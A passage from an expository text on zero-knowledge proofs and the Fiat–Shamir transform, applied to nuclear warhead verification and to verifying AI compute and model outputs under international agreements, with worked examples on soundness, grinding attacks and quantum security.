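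In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the same three researchers developed this into a protocol with neutron detectors and tested it in simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then built a version, described in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They sent neutrons through an object into seven detectors, where the neutrons produced bubbles. With no object in the way, each detector would collect about 1,191 bubbles over ten exposures.

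Before the inspection, the host privately loads each detector with as many bubbles as the object will prevent by blocking neutrons. If a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles at some position, the host loads 491. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,191 bubbles, whatever the warhead's design. The inspector sees only random scatter around a number both sides agreed on beforehand. As Philippe and colleagues point out, the inspector could have generated such data alone, as the verifier can in Schnorr's protocol.

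The host could cheat by bringing a fake warhead with detectors loaded to match it. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns the sets of detectors to the objects, one of which is a reference warhead the inspector already accepts as real. With one reference and one fake, the cheat passes only if the inspector picks the pairing the host hoped for, which has a probability of 1/2. In a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

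With more objects, the host's best strategy is to fake everything except the reference. Suppose there are ten objects and a mismatch goes undetected 10% of the time. The reference gets the one honest set of detectors with probability 1/10, in which case the host escapes detection. In the other 9/10 of cases, the host still escapes 10% of the time. Its total chance of escaping detection is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19, the figure Philippe and colleagues give. Repeating the test reduces this chance.

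Their experiment used aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. The detectors clearly exposed three of the four fakes. The fourth had a single aluminium cube in place of a steel one. A genuine object would give such a result by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers recommend a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences that small.

A later experiment, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), used slower neutrons that are sensitive to isotopes. The host hides the object's composition by adding a filter that the inspector never sees. The inspector can infer at most the combined mass and isotopes of the two, and one or two kilograms of plutonium in the filter would make that information useless.

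A state that did not attend has no reason to be convinced by this, because anyone can write down counts that scatter around 1,191. The host and the inspector could also have agreed beforehand which detectors would go with the fake, just as the reporter and the actor in the cave agreed on a list of lefts and rights. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, reviewed the 2014 protocol at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They noticed that arms control reverses the usual wish for non-transferable proofs. The host and the inspector may both want to show other states that the test succeeded, and those states want to know that the two did not collude.

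Marleau and colleagues also stress that the test shows only that the objects are alike, so they could all be empty containers. The inspector's conviction depends on the reference warhead being genuine, which is why it might be taken from a deployed missile and then kept under guard. A state that wasn't present would have to trust that history as well.

An absent state could take part in the draw remotely by committing to a number that helps decide which detectors go where. This would stop the host and the inspector from fixing the pairing in advance, but somebody the absent state trusts would still have to watch the detectors go to the right objects.

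### Re-running samples of AI work

States may one day agree to limit how they develop or use AI, and each would want to check what the others' data centres are doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe a method in which the owner of a data centre declares what its chips have computed and a verifier repeats randomly chosen parts. For training, the verifier takes two successive saved copies of the model and checks that the declared training leads from one to the other. For a model in use, it reruns a sample of the declared prompts and compares the answers.

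The verifier, which could be a rival government or an international body like the one that inspects civilian nuclear plants, draws the samples. As with any challenge, the owner must commit to its records first, because an owner that knew the sample in advance could falsify everything else without risk. If 1% of the declared jobs are false, 300 random checks miss all of them with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 5%.

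Random sampling often misses rare faults. Baker and colleagues describe an owner who joins the records of two training runs and presents them as one. Only the join is false, and a sample will probably miss it, so they suggest running tests that take little compute on every segment. They also concede that the known defences rest on rules of thumb, so new attacks may still succeed.

Another objection is that the owner and the verifier must both trust the computers that repeat the work. These computers handle the owner's secret models and data, so the owner must be sure that they leak nothing, while the verifier must be sure that their reports are accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

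Cankaya (2026) tries to do without it in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Devices on the data centre's network cables send hashes of all traffic to the verifier, and the owner keeps the data. Later the verifier picks a random set of hashes, and the owner must hand over the matching data inside its own facility. Each side's computers repeat the work separately, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. Data that are missing or don't match their hash count as a failed challenge.

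This system has a problem similar to the one with an institution that refuses to open its commitment. A dishonest computer could disagree on purpose to signal one bit of secret information to the outside. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance how many such faults they will tolerate before investigating.

Repeated work also has to give the same answer, and AI chips often produce slightly different results because they add numbers in a different order. A verifier that tolerates small differences lets the owner hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces. In the worst case, the owner of a centre with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a terabyte-sized model in under three days. Exact repetition would prevent this, and it is becoming more practical. Roy Rinberg of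 Harvard presented a prototype in May that overcomes the variation, according to the organisation FAR.AI's report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that the owner prove the sampled steps in zero knowledge, so that the verifier never handles the data. During training, the owner publishes hashes of intermediate results. The verifier signs the last hash so that the record can't be changed, and only then reveals which steps and entries it wants proved. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing them all. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, a sample of that size finds an error less than 0.5% of the time.

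Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a usable prototype to take about three years. Earlier systems proved single steps of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for models with up to 13 billion weights, but only in a simplified arithmetic that differs from the arithmetic AI chips use. The new design would check the chips' own arithmetic. Its designers think the hardest part will be proving backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, for models of a useful size.

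In all these proposals, only the party that draws the samples has direct grounds to be convinced. Other states could check the zero-knowledge proofs too, but those proofs cover only the sampled entries, and a state that did not draw the samples has to trust that the owner could not predict them. Treaty members could fix this by drawing the samples jointly, or by using a beacon number published after the owner's hashes are timestamped. Where computers repeat the work instead, a fair draw is not enough. A third state also needs its own machine in the room, or it has to trust that the owner and the verifier did not agree on a false result.

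## Replacing the verifier's challenges with a hash

The company with thirty institutions to convince can also compute the challenges itself, without any outside draw. A dishonest verifier in Schnorr's protocol could already turn a session into evidence for outsiders by sending a hash of the prover's first message as the challenge. In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover openly computes this hash itself, so nobody has to send challenges.

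### Fiat and Shamir's identity cards

The method dates from *How To Prove Yourself* (1986), in which Fiat and Shamir looked for a way to make unforgeable smart cards. They were thinking of passports that hostile governments photocopy and credit card numbers that thieves copy onto blank cards.

In their scheme, a card issuer publishes a modulus n, the product of two primes that only the issuer knows. Anyone can compute k public numbers from the holder's name and other details. For each public number v, the card stores a secret s with s²·v = 1 modulo n. Without the two primes, nobody knows a practical way to calculate these secrets. The card proves that it has them in t rounds like this:

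1. The card picks a random r and sends its square, x = r².
2. The verifier sends k random bits, one for each secret.
3. The card multiplies r by the secrets whose bit is 1, and sends the product.
4. The verifier squares the product, multiplies it by the public numbers whose bit is 1, and checks that the result is x.

A cheat who correctly guesses the bits can prepare an x to suit them, so the chance of success is 1/2^k per round and 1/2^(kt) over t rounds. With five secrets and four rounds, that is about one in a million.

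A shop that has checked a card this way has no evidence to show a judge, because it could have made up the exchange. Fiat and Shamir wanted signatures, which only the card could have produced. They noticed that the verifier's bits contain no information and matter only because the card can't predict them, so they replaced the verifier with a public function f whose output looks random.

To sign a message m, the card picks all t random numbers at once and squares them to get x1, ..., xt. It computes f(m, x1, ..., xt), takes the first kt bits as the challenges, and works out the answers. The signature consists of these bits and answers. A reader calculates the squares from the signature, applies f to the message and the squares, and checks that the first kt bits match those in the signature.

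The paper also has an intermediate version, in which the card sends f(m, x) instead of x and the verifier still picks the challenge bits. This assures the verifier that the message came from the card, but a judge still can't tell whether it did. A signature therefore requires taking the challenge from the hash, as well as hashing the message.

### Checking that the verifier keeps no secrets

The transform works only for public-coin protocols, so the prover must first check that the verifier sends only fresh random values. Schnorr's protocol, sumcheck and the identity card protocol all meet this condition.

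Replacing the verifier's challenges with a hash fails for a protocol described in *Lecture 6* (Rubinfeld and de Castro, 2017). The prover wants to show that two networks differ in more than the labels on their nodes. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, relabels its nodes at random, and asks the prover which network it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ in more than their labels, but can only guess if they don't.

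If a hash supplied the coin toss and the relabelling, the prover could compute the hash too, so it would know the right answer even if the networks were the same. If the hash instead supplied only a network, with no coin toss behind it, a reader would have nothing to compare the prover's answer with.

The solution is to switch to a public-coin protocol, which Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem guarantees exists. For networks, this protocol relies on counting. A six-node network without symmetries has 720 relabelled versions, so two such networks have 720 distinct versions between them if they are the same and 1,440 if they differ. The verifier picks a random function and asks the prover for a version that the function maps to zero. The prover succeeds more often when there are 1,440 versions, and the difference becomes clear over many runs. The verifier's choice of function doesn't need to be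 secret, so a hash could make it instead.

This problem remains for proofs about quantum computations. Someone with a quantum computer may want to prove a result to people with only ordinary computers, but according to *On Removing Interaction from Quantum Proofs* (2026), the known protocols for this require the verifier to keep private information. Other protocols are public-coin, but the prover's messages are quantum states, and measuring a hash of such a message can disturb it so much that the verifier rejects an honest proof.

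### Computing the challenges

The prover can't draw its own challenges, because readers would have no reason to believe that it drew them fairly. Hashing the round number, so that the first challenge is H(1) and the second is H(2), doesn't work either. The prover would know these values in advance, even though it couldn't choose them. If H(1) were 5, it could send the line 47X + 82 from the earlier forgery and prove that the sum is 17.

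Each challenge therefore has to depend on the message that it tests. The prover proceeds as follows:

1. Write down the exact statement, with every public value it mentions.
2. Work out the first message as in the interactive protocol.
3. Hash the statement together with this message. The result is the first challenge.
4. Work out the next message, hash the statement and all messages so far to get the next challenge, and continue in this way to the end of the protocol.
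5. Publish the statement and the messages.

A reader recomputes every challenge and then runs the verifier's usual checks. The prover doesn't need to publish the challenges, since readers shouldn't trust the prover to supply them.

*Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a draft specification for the Internet Research Task Force, sets out these steps. Its hash function keeps a running state, so the prover can add each new message without hashing the earlier ones again.

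Orrù and Yun also explain how to turn a hash function's output, a string of bits, into a number in the right range. Suppose the output had only four bits, giving a number from 0 to 15, and the protocol needed a challenge from 0 to 10. Reducing modulo 11 would make each of 0 to 4 twice as likely as each of the other challenges, because 11 to 15 wrap around to them. They therefore take 16 more bytes of output than the range requires, which reduces the unevenness to at most 1/2^128.

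### Schnorr's protocol as a signature

In Schnorr's protocol, the statement is "I know an x such that 2^x = 13 modulo 23", and the challenge is c = H(g, y, a). The prover picks r = 5 as before and computes the first message a = 9. Suppose H(2, 13, 9) is 8. The answer is z = 5 + 8·7 = 61, which is 6 modulo 11, and the prover publishes 9 and 6.

A reader hashes 2, 13 and 9, gets 8, and checks that 2^6 = 9 · 13^8 modulo 23. The left side is 18. On the right, 13^8 is 2, and 9 · 2 is also 18, so the reader accepts.

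The forger who worked backwards chose the challenge 3 and the answer 9, then calculated the first message 12 to fit. A reader now ignores the forger's 3 and computes H(2, 13, 12). If the hash is 5, the check fails because 2^9 is 6 but 12 · 13^5 is 2. The forger can try another first message, but it will have a new hash. Nobody can compute the challenge until the message exists, so a reader now knows that the message came first, which a transcript could not show.

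To turn the proof into a signature, the prover includes a message m in the hash, so that c = H(g, y, a, m). Suppose the message is "Pay Bob 100 euros" and the hash is 3. With r = 5, the answer is 4, as in the first Schnorr session. If Bob changes the 100 to 900, the hash changes, say to 10. The bank then compares 2^4, which is 16, with 9 · 13^10, which is 6, and rejects the order.

This example makes a serious mistake by using r = 5 for both the proof and the signature. The same first message now has two published answers, 6 for the challenge 8 and 4 for the challenge 3, and anyone can calculate the secret 7 from them, as before. In the interactive protocol, someone had to get the prover to answer twice, but here the prover has published both answers itself. Orrù and Yun warn against reusing r for this reason. A signer needs a new r for every signature.

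### Sumcheck without a verifier

For sumcheck, the statement is the polynomial f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2 + 3, the modulus 97 and the claimed sum 16. The prover computes the first line, g1 = 4X + 6, and then the first challenge, H(f, 16, g1). Suppose this challenge is 20. The line's value at 20 is 86, so the prover now has to show that f(20,0) + f(20,1) = 86.

The prover works out the second line, g2 = f(20, X) = 40X + 23, and publishes both lines. It doesn't need the second challenge, H(f, 16, g1, g2), because only the final check uses it.

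A reader first checks that 6 + 10 = 16, computes the challenge 20, and checks that 23 + 63 = 86. If the second hash is 31, the reader then compares g2(31) with f(20, 31). Both are 1,263, which is 2 modulo 97, so the reader accepts.

A cheat who claims 17 can still write down 47X + 82, which works if the first challenge is 5. But the challenge is now H(f, 17, 47X + 82), which might be 61. At 61 this line equals 39 and the true line equals 56, so the cheat still has a false claim to defend. The cheat can find a line that would work for 61, such as 8X + 53, which also adds up to 17 and equals 56 at 61. But hashing that line gives a new challenge, perhaps 30, so the cheat is no better off.

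### What changes for the prover and the readers

The company now publishes one file, which strangers can copy and check years later. Separate interactive sessions can give different results, but everyone who checks the file correctly gets the same one, so if a cheat forges a proof, they will all accept it.

Fiat and Shamir point out that few people would present a forged passport at an airport if it had a one-in-a-million chance of working. Even if the only penalty were losing a card that costs a dollar to make, each success would cost about a million dollars. A signature forger avoids any such penalty by testing attempts in private and sending only one that works. Fiat and Shamir therefore raised the number of challenge bits from 20 for identification to at least 72 for signatures.

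Unlike interactive sumcheck, the hashed version is an argument, meaning that its soundness depends on how much computing a cheating prover can do. A prover who falsely claims that the sum is 17 can choose among 97 · 97 = 9,409 pairs of lines that pass the checks on their sums. Each pair has about a 1 in 97 chance of also passing the final check, so about 97 acceptable proofs of the false sum probably exist. With a large enough modulus, such proofs are so rare that no realistic search would find one, but a prover with unlimited computing power still could.

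In their security analysis, Fiat and Shamir assume that f is a truly random function, a setting now called the *random oracle model*. Under this assumption, they show that anyone who could forge signatures efficiently could also factor n.

The transform also removes a risk for provers with secrets, because a verifier can no longer choose challenges to try to learn the key. According to Orrù and Yun, the hashed proof is zero-knowledge if the interactive protocol is zero-knowledge against honest verifiers. This holds only under a definition of zero-knowledge that lets the simulator choose the hash function's outputs.

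Readers can't do that, so they can't produce such proofs. If making a proof requires a secret key, the key's owner can no longer deny making the proof. Fiat and Shamir note that a strong signature scheme can't be zero-knowledge in the original sense, because everyone can recognize a valid signature but only the signer can make one.

### Signatures, elections and proofs about AI

The Fiat–Shamir transform was first used for digital signatures, and many internet standards now contain Schnorr-type proofs whose challenges are computed with a hash. Slides from the IETF, which develops those standards, list a 2017 standard for Schnorr's proof itself. In a 2023 standard, a server uses such a proof to show that it applied the right secret key to data it could not see.

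In some electronic voting systems, each voter encrypts a 0 or a 1, and the system adds up the encrypted votes without decrypting them individually. A dishonest voter could encrypt 100 instead, so each voter attaches a proof that the ballot encrypts a 0 or a 1. The system posts the ballot and the proof on a public board. Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, consider the Fiat–Shamir transform essential here because it lets anyone check the ballots at any time. With an interactive proof, every voter would have to be available to answer challenges from every observer.

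The third main use is in zkSNARKs, including those for AI models. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a service that runs a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers, often for training) and proves that it calculated the scores correctly. Its prototype uses sumcheck and other protocols, and computes every challenge with a hash function designed to be efficient inside such proofs.

According to *zkComposer* (2026), the transform is standard in systems that prove machine-learning computations, since live interaction is rarely practical. But it limits the prover's speed, because these systems prove a neural network one layer at a time, and each layer's challenges depend on all the earlier messages. The prover can't start on a layer until it has proved all the previous ones, even if it has enough computers to work on every layer at once.

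## Working out how much assurance a hashed proof gives

When a hash replaces the verifier, a cheating prover can test attempts in private, as many times as its computing power allows. Cryptographers call this *grinding*. The assurance a hashed proof gives therefore depends on the chance that one attempt succeeds and on how many attempts the prover can make.

### Counting a cheat's attempts

In 1993 Bellare and Rogaway turned Fiat and Shamir's assumption of a truly random hash function into a general framework, the random oracle model. The model replaces the hash function with an imaginary table that starts empty. The first lookup of an input fills in a random output, and later lookups return the same output. Real hash functions only approximate such a table.

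If the statement is false and the protocol has a single challenge and soundness error ε, at most a fraction ε of the challenges have an acceptable answer, whatever first message the cheating prover picks. The prover must fix that message before looking up the challenge, so each lookup succeeds with probability at most ε, whatever the earlier ones returned. After Q lookups, the probability that at least one has succeeded is at most Q·ε. The prover could also submit a proof without looking up its challenge, which adds one guess and makes the bound (Q + 1)·ε.

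Schnorr's protocol needs a different argument, because its statement is true. An acceptable answer exists for every challenge, and a cheat without the secret just can't find it. Pointcheval and Stern solved this in 1996 with a method now known as the *forking lemma*. It turns any program that forges proofs into a way of calculating the secret:

1. Run the forging program and fill the table with random values as it makes its lookups. Suppose it ends with the first message 9, for which the table holds the challenge 3, and the answer 4.
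2. Run the program again with the same coin tosses and the same table, up to the moment when it looked up 9. From there on, draw new values, so that 9 now gets the challenge 8, for example.
3. If the program ends with the first message 9 again, its answer this time is 6. The two answers give the secret 7, by the same subtraction as before.

So if nobody can calculate secrets from public keys, nobody has a program that forges proofs.

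The second run often ends with a different first message, because a forger that makes Q hash lookups can base its proof on any of them. According to *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* (Attema, Fehr and Klooß, 2023), two runs of a forger that succeeds with probability p reveal the secret with probability only about p²/Q. This weakens the guarantee. Suppose the best way to calculate a secret takes 2^128 steps, and a forger always succeeds after 2^64 hashes. Extracting the secret from it would take about 2^64 pairs of runs, or 2^129 steps. That is no faster than calculating the secret directly, so the lemma does not rule this forger out. Nobody knows how to build such a forger, and designers usually ignore the weaker guarantee when they choose key sizes.

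### From soundness error to computing time

An error of 1/2^40 is small enough for one live session, where a cheating prover has less than one chance in a trillion. If a hash supplies the challenges, the prover can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, which takes about 2^40 attempts. A computer that makes 2^30 hashes a second, or about a billion, can do this in 2^10 seconds, about 17 minutes.

| Soundness error | Time to forge with one computer | With a million computers |
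|---|---|---|
| 1/2^40 | 17 minutes | A thousandth of a second |
| 1/2^60 | 34 years | 17 minutes |
| 1/2^80 | 36 million years | 34 years |
| 1/2^100 | 37 trillion years | 36 million years |
| 1/2^128 | 10^22 years | 10^16 years |

These times assume that each attempt takes one hash. An attempt often takes more work, since the cheat also has to build a message each time. Even so, an error of 1/2^60, which was small enough for the company's live sessions with thirty institutions, seems to leave too little margin for a file that strangers will rely on for years. An error of 1/2^128 makes forgery infeasible.

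The sumcheck example modulo 97 gives no protection once a hash replaces the verifier. A cheating prover can hash one false first line after another until it gets a lucky challenge, which takes about 97 tries on average, and then follow the protocol honestly.

### Rounds in sequence and in parallel

Suppose a protocol with one-bit challenges, like the one in the cave story, is repeated forty times. A live verifier's error is 1/2^40 whether the prover goes through the rounds one after another or sends all forty first messages together. When a hash supplies the challenges, the two arrangements give enormously different assurance.

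When the rounds run in sequence, each round's challenge is a hash of the messages so far. The cheat guesses the first challenge bit, prepares a message to suit it, and computes the hash. If the guess is wrong, it tries another message, and on average it needs two tries. It then does the same for the second round. If it guesses wrong there, it replaces only the second message, because the first challenge doesn't depend on that message. After about 80 tries, the cheat has a complete proof of 40 rounds.

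When the rounds run in parallel, a single hash of all forty first messages returns all forty bits. If one bit is wrong, the cheat has to change a message, which produces a new set of forty bits, so cheating takes about 2^40 tries. Fiat and Shamir's signatures work this way. If they had hashed round by round, forging a signature in their example with four rounds of five bits would have taken about 4 · 32 = 128 tries instead of about a million.

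The weakness of the sequential version also keeps live sessions deniable. Even if a dishonest verifier computes its one-bit challenges by hashing, the transcript proves nothing to outsiders, because anyone could have made it in about 80 tries. If the rounds run in parallel, a forger needs about 2^40 tries, so the verifier's transcript is real evidence. A designer should therefore choose parallel rounds for a proof that others will check, and sequential rounds for a session that should stay private.

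*Digital signature schemes based on code equivalence and syndrome decoding* (Arpin, López and colleagues, 2026) works out how many parallel copies of a protocol a signature needs. If each challenge has S possible values, κ copies reduce the error to 1/S^κ, so a protocol with one-bit challenges needs 128 copies to reach 1/2^128. Schnorr's protocol needs only one copy because its challenges come from a large enough range.

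Parallel copies don't always help, even with a live verifier. *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments* (2025) states that they reduce the error exponentially for proofs in the strict sense, but not for every argument. They do work for three-message arguments, including protocols structured like Schnorr's.

### Measuring soundness round by round

The attack on sequential rounds also works with larger challenges. Suppose a designer runs a protocol with 40-bit challenges three times in a row to get an error of 1/2^120. Once the protocol is hashed, an attacker can forge a proof after about 3 · 2^40 attempts, which take the computer in the table 51 minutes.

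In 2016, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner introduced a measure for this called *state-restoration soundness*. It is a protocol's soundness against a cheat who may return to any earlier point of a live session, send a different message and receive a new challenge. Hashing gives a cheat the same freedom. For a protocol with μ challenges, they proved that Q attempts multiply the error by at most the binomial coefficient "Q choose μ", which grows roughly like Q^μ.

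The general bound is often useless. The company's sumcheck has thirty rounds and an error of 1/2^60. For a cheat who computes 64 hashes, the bound multiplies that error by "64 choose 30", which is more than 2^60. The result is above 1, so the bound gives no assurance.

Sumcheck is much safer than that. In the repeated protocol, a cheating prover needs a lucky challenge in every round, and hashing lets it retry each round until it gets one, then move on to the next. In sumcheck, one lucky challenge in any round is enough, and the soundness error already accounts for this, so hashing adds only the chance to retry.

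*Round-by-round soundness*, which Canetti, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, captures the difference. It requires a rule that marks every partial record of a session as doomed or not doomed. The formal definition, which *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) restates, describes the rule as a "state function". The rule has to meet three conditions:

- For a false statement, the empty record is doomed.
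- Whatever message the prover adds to a doomed record, the next challenge rescues it with a chance of at most ε.
- The verifier rejects every complete record that is doomed.

A cheating prover can then succeed only if some hash query turns a doomed transcript into one that is no longer doomed. Each query has at most an ε chance of doing this, so the chance that at least one of Q queries does it is at most Q·ε, regardless of the number of rounds.

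A sumcheck record is doomed while the claim the prover still has to defend is false. The round-by-round error is 1/97 in the small example. If the company's thirty rounds contribute equally to its error of 1/2^60, each has an error of about 1/2^65, and a forger needs about 2^65 hashes. Forty one-bit rounds run in sequence have a round-by-round error of 1/2, although their live error is 1/2^40.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for proving that a commercial AI service ran the model it declared. A hash first selects which parts of the computation the provider must prove, and the proof then continues for many more rounds. A cheating provider can settle on one bad selection and spend the rest of its effort grinding the later challenges. The paper therefore warns that it is wrong to calculate the overall chance of successful cheating by multiplying the chance for one fixed selection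 by the number of selections the provider can try.

### Protocols that lose little, and one that loses a lot

Round-by-round arguments work best when the witness can be read directly from the forger's lookups, as it can for commitments made with a hash. For protocols like Schnorr's, finding the witness requires running the forger again. Attema and colleagues showed that a large class of these protocols also loses very little security.

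Their result covers *special-sound* protocols, in which anyone who can answer enough different challenges can calculate the witness. For Schnorr's protocol, answers to two different challenges after the same first message are enough. A protocol with several rounds requires a tree of sessions that branches at every challenge. If κ is the chance that a live verifier accepts a prover who doesn't know the witness, the chance for the hashed version is at most (Q + 1)·κ, regardless of the number of rounds. This bound is close to the best possible, since a cheat can make Q/μ separate attempts at the whole protocol and has a chance of about Q·κ/μ of succeeding.

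The difficulty was to build the tree without too many runs. After a change to the table, the forger usually finishes a different proof, so only about one rerun in Q is useful. A naive method builds a complete subtree before checking whether it belongs to the right proof, which wastes a factor of Q at each level, or Q^μ in total. Attema and colleagues run the forger once and build the subtree only if it finishes the right proof. Wikström found a similar result independently.

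The same researchers also found an attack on parallel copies of protocols with more than one challenge. Suppose a designer tries to rescue the sumcheck example by running ten copies side by side and hashing all ten lines together. For a live verifier, the error falls from 2/97 to (2/97)^10, which is about 1/2^56. But a copy needs luck in only one of its two rounds, so the cheat can divide the work:

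1. It varies the first lines until five of the ten copies get a lucky challenge. This takes about 34 million hashes, since any five will do.
2. It continues those five copies honestly and varies the second lines of the other five until all of them are lucky at once. This takes about 97^5 hashes, or 8.6 billion.

At a billion hashes a second, the attack takes about eight seconds, whereas 2^56 attempts would take two years. Attema and colleagues prove that typical special-sound protocols with μ challenges lose security in this way by a factor that grows like Q^μ. They name affected protocols based on lattices, a common basis for cryptography meant to resist quantum computers.

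CROSS, one of the signature schemes that Arpin and colleagues describe, is vulnerable to this attack because each copy has two challenges, a number and then a single bit, and the scheme hashes many copies in parallel. Its designers have to add copies to compensate. A larger challenge range avoids the problem where the protocol allows one. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving a language model's output, works modulo a 31-bit prime for speed but draws its sumcheck challenges from a larger number system with about 2^124 elements, so one copy is enough.

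### Cheats with quantum computers

A quantum computer can apply a hash function to many inputs at once, in superposition. Boneh and colleagues proposed the *quantum random oracle model* in 2011 to cover attackers who can do this. The older security proofs don't carry over directly, because they rely on reading the forger's lookups, and reading a quantum lookup disturbs the forger's computation.

Don, Fehr, Majenz and Schaffner found a general solution in *Security of the Fiat-Shamir Transformation in the Quantum Random-Oracle Model* (2019). Their method reads only one lookup, picked at random, and replaces its output with a live verifier's challenge. This turns a quantum forger of hashed proofs into a cheat against the live protocol whose chance of success is smaller by a factor of about q², where q is the number of quantum lookups. Liu and Zhandry independently proved a similar result with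 a factor of about q⁹.

A year later, *The Measure-and-Reprogram Technique 2.0* (Don, Fehr and Majenz, 2020) simplified the proof and extended it to protocols with n challenges, for which the loss is about q^(2n). It also showed that these losses are nearly the smallest possible in general. For protocols like Schnorr's, Grover's quantum search algorithm can look for a challenge and answer whose matching first message hashes to that challenge. With q lookups, it succeeds about q² times as often as a single guess.

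A quantum attacker therefore needs only about 2^64 lookups to forge a proof with a 128-bit challenge, and raising that to 2^128 takes a 256-bit challenge. The lower number is less worrying because Grover's lookups have to run one after another, so a million quantum computers would finish only about a thousand times sooner than one. The calculation hardly matters for Schnorr's own protocol, since a large quantum computer could work out the secret key with Shor's algorithm.

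For hashed proofs, Don and colleagues are right that there is no reason to repeat a protocol in sequence when it could run in parallel. In live sessions, though, deniability is a good reason to repeat it in sequence.

*Improved Quantum Lifting by Coherent Measure-and-Reprogram* (Cojocaru, Garay and colleagues, 2025) later tightened the bound for search problems that involve k hash values by a factor of roughly (k!)², which is about 2^44 for ten values.

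Another option is a transform by Unruh, which *CRT-Decomposed Σ-Protocols for CSIDH* (2026) applies to a signature scheme. In each round with two possible challenges, the prover publishes commitments to both answers and opens the one that the hash selects. The forger's hash lookups in a single run can then reveal the secret, which avoids the loss from running the forger twice, but the proofs are longer.

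All this concerns protocols with ordinary messages. For protocols whose messages are quantum states, *On Removing Interaction from Quantum Proofs* gives evidence that no general transform like Fiat–Shamir exists. If such a transform had small errors and questioned the original prover only once, quantum computers could efficiently solve every problem whose solutions they can check, which is very unlikely.

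### Reading a claimed number of bits

Security of b bits usually means that a cheat needs about 2^b hash computations, or that each one has at most a 1/2^b chance of succeeding. The number means little without its derivation. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by the company noze, examines the launch post for Attestable, which offers proofs of AI outputs and claims 100 bits of security. According to noze, the post does not name the proof system or publish a soundness analysis, so nobody outside can check the claim.

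Where an analysis exists, the first step is to find out which error it bounds. The soundness error of the live protocol is not enough for a hashed proof with several rounds. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) covers only the live protocol, and states that a claim about the hashed one would need a separate argument with its own assumptions and a stated loss. Solberg gives the right kind of figure for Sable, a round-by-round error of 1/2^103.4. This is the error of the weakest round, and a proof for 4,096 tokens draws about 510,000 challenges.

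The next step is to find how much of the figure comes from added *proof-of-work*, which accounts for 30 of Sable's 103.4 bits. The protocol itself provides the other 73.4. Before Sable's prover learns which parts of its committed data it must open, it has to find a number whose hash meets a condition that only about one hash in 2^30 satisfies. An honest prover does this search once per proof, but a cheat has to repeat it for every attempt, so counting the 30 bits is legitimate. However, cheap hashing hardware reduces the cost, and a quantum computer using Grover's algorithm could do each search in about 2^15 steps.

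The assurance also depends on whether the bound is proved or conjectured. Sable's verifier opens 153 random positions in the committed data. Solberg relies on proved theorems, under which each position has up to about a 0.72 chance of missing a cheat and so contributes 0.48 bits. Some designers instead rely on a conjecture that would give a full bit per position in a system like this, so the 153 positions would appear to provide 153 bits. Solberg also points out that no published theorem covers the exact way Sable combines its checks, and supplies an argument for that step.

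The assumptions behind a proof's security may matter more than the number of bits. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a language model, arrives at about 127 bits by adding up the chances of each kind of failure. The chance that a cheating prover gets lucky with the challenges contributes only 1/2^209. Nearly all the rest depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, so a large quantum computer could reduce the 127 bits to almost nothing. Sable relies on hash functions instead, but its theorem covers only ordinary computers. *FlashProve-Next* also makes no claim about quantum attackers.

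The last step is to compare the figure with the number of attempts expected over the system's life. *FlashProve-Next* allows for 2^64 attempts, including proofs that the provider starts and abandons, and accepts a total chance of 1/2^40 that any false proof gets through. This takes 64 + 40 = 104 bits, plus a little more to leave room for other errors. Sable's 103.4 bits leave a chance of about one in 700 billion that a false proof gets through after 2^64 hashes.

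Allowing for repeated attempts can more than double the number of checks. If half of a provider's declared computation is false, a live inspector who checks 40 random parts has a 1/2^40 chance of missing the fraud. For a hashed proof, *FlashProve-Next* requires 105 checks on each of three kinds of work, because the provider can keep changing its commitments until the hash selects parts that are correct. If only a tenth is false, the number of checks rises from 264 with a live inspector to 691 with a hashed proof.

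## Choosing the hash function and judging what is proved about it

Every estimate so far treats the hash function as a table of random values. No computer could store such a table, so real systems use a published function such as SHA-256 or SHA-3, whose code fits on a page or two. A cheating prover can study that code, run it inside another program, or give it to a program as data. None of this is possible with a random table, so security proofs in the random oracle model don't cover attacks that use the code.

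### A signature scheme that fails with every real hash function

In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi designed a signature scheme that is secure with a random table but insecure with any real hash function.

The construction adds a trap to a secure scheme. Before signing a message m, the signer checks whether H(m), where H is the system's hash function, equals the SHA-256 hash of m. If it does, the signer publishes the secret key. If H is a random table, the two hashes match with probability only 1/2^256, so the trap does no harm. But if H is SHA-256, they always match, and the signer reveals the key when signing the first message.

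A designer could avoid this trap by using SHA-3 for H. Canetti and colleagues therefore built one that works against every choice:

1. The signer reads the message m as the code of a program and runs that program with m itself as the input.
2. If the result equals H(m), the signer publishes the secret key. Otherwise the signer signs m as usual.

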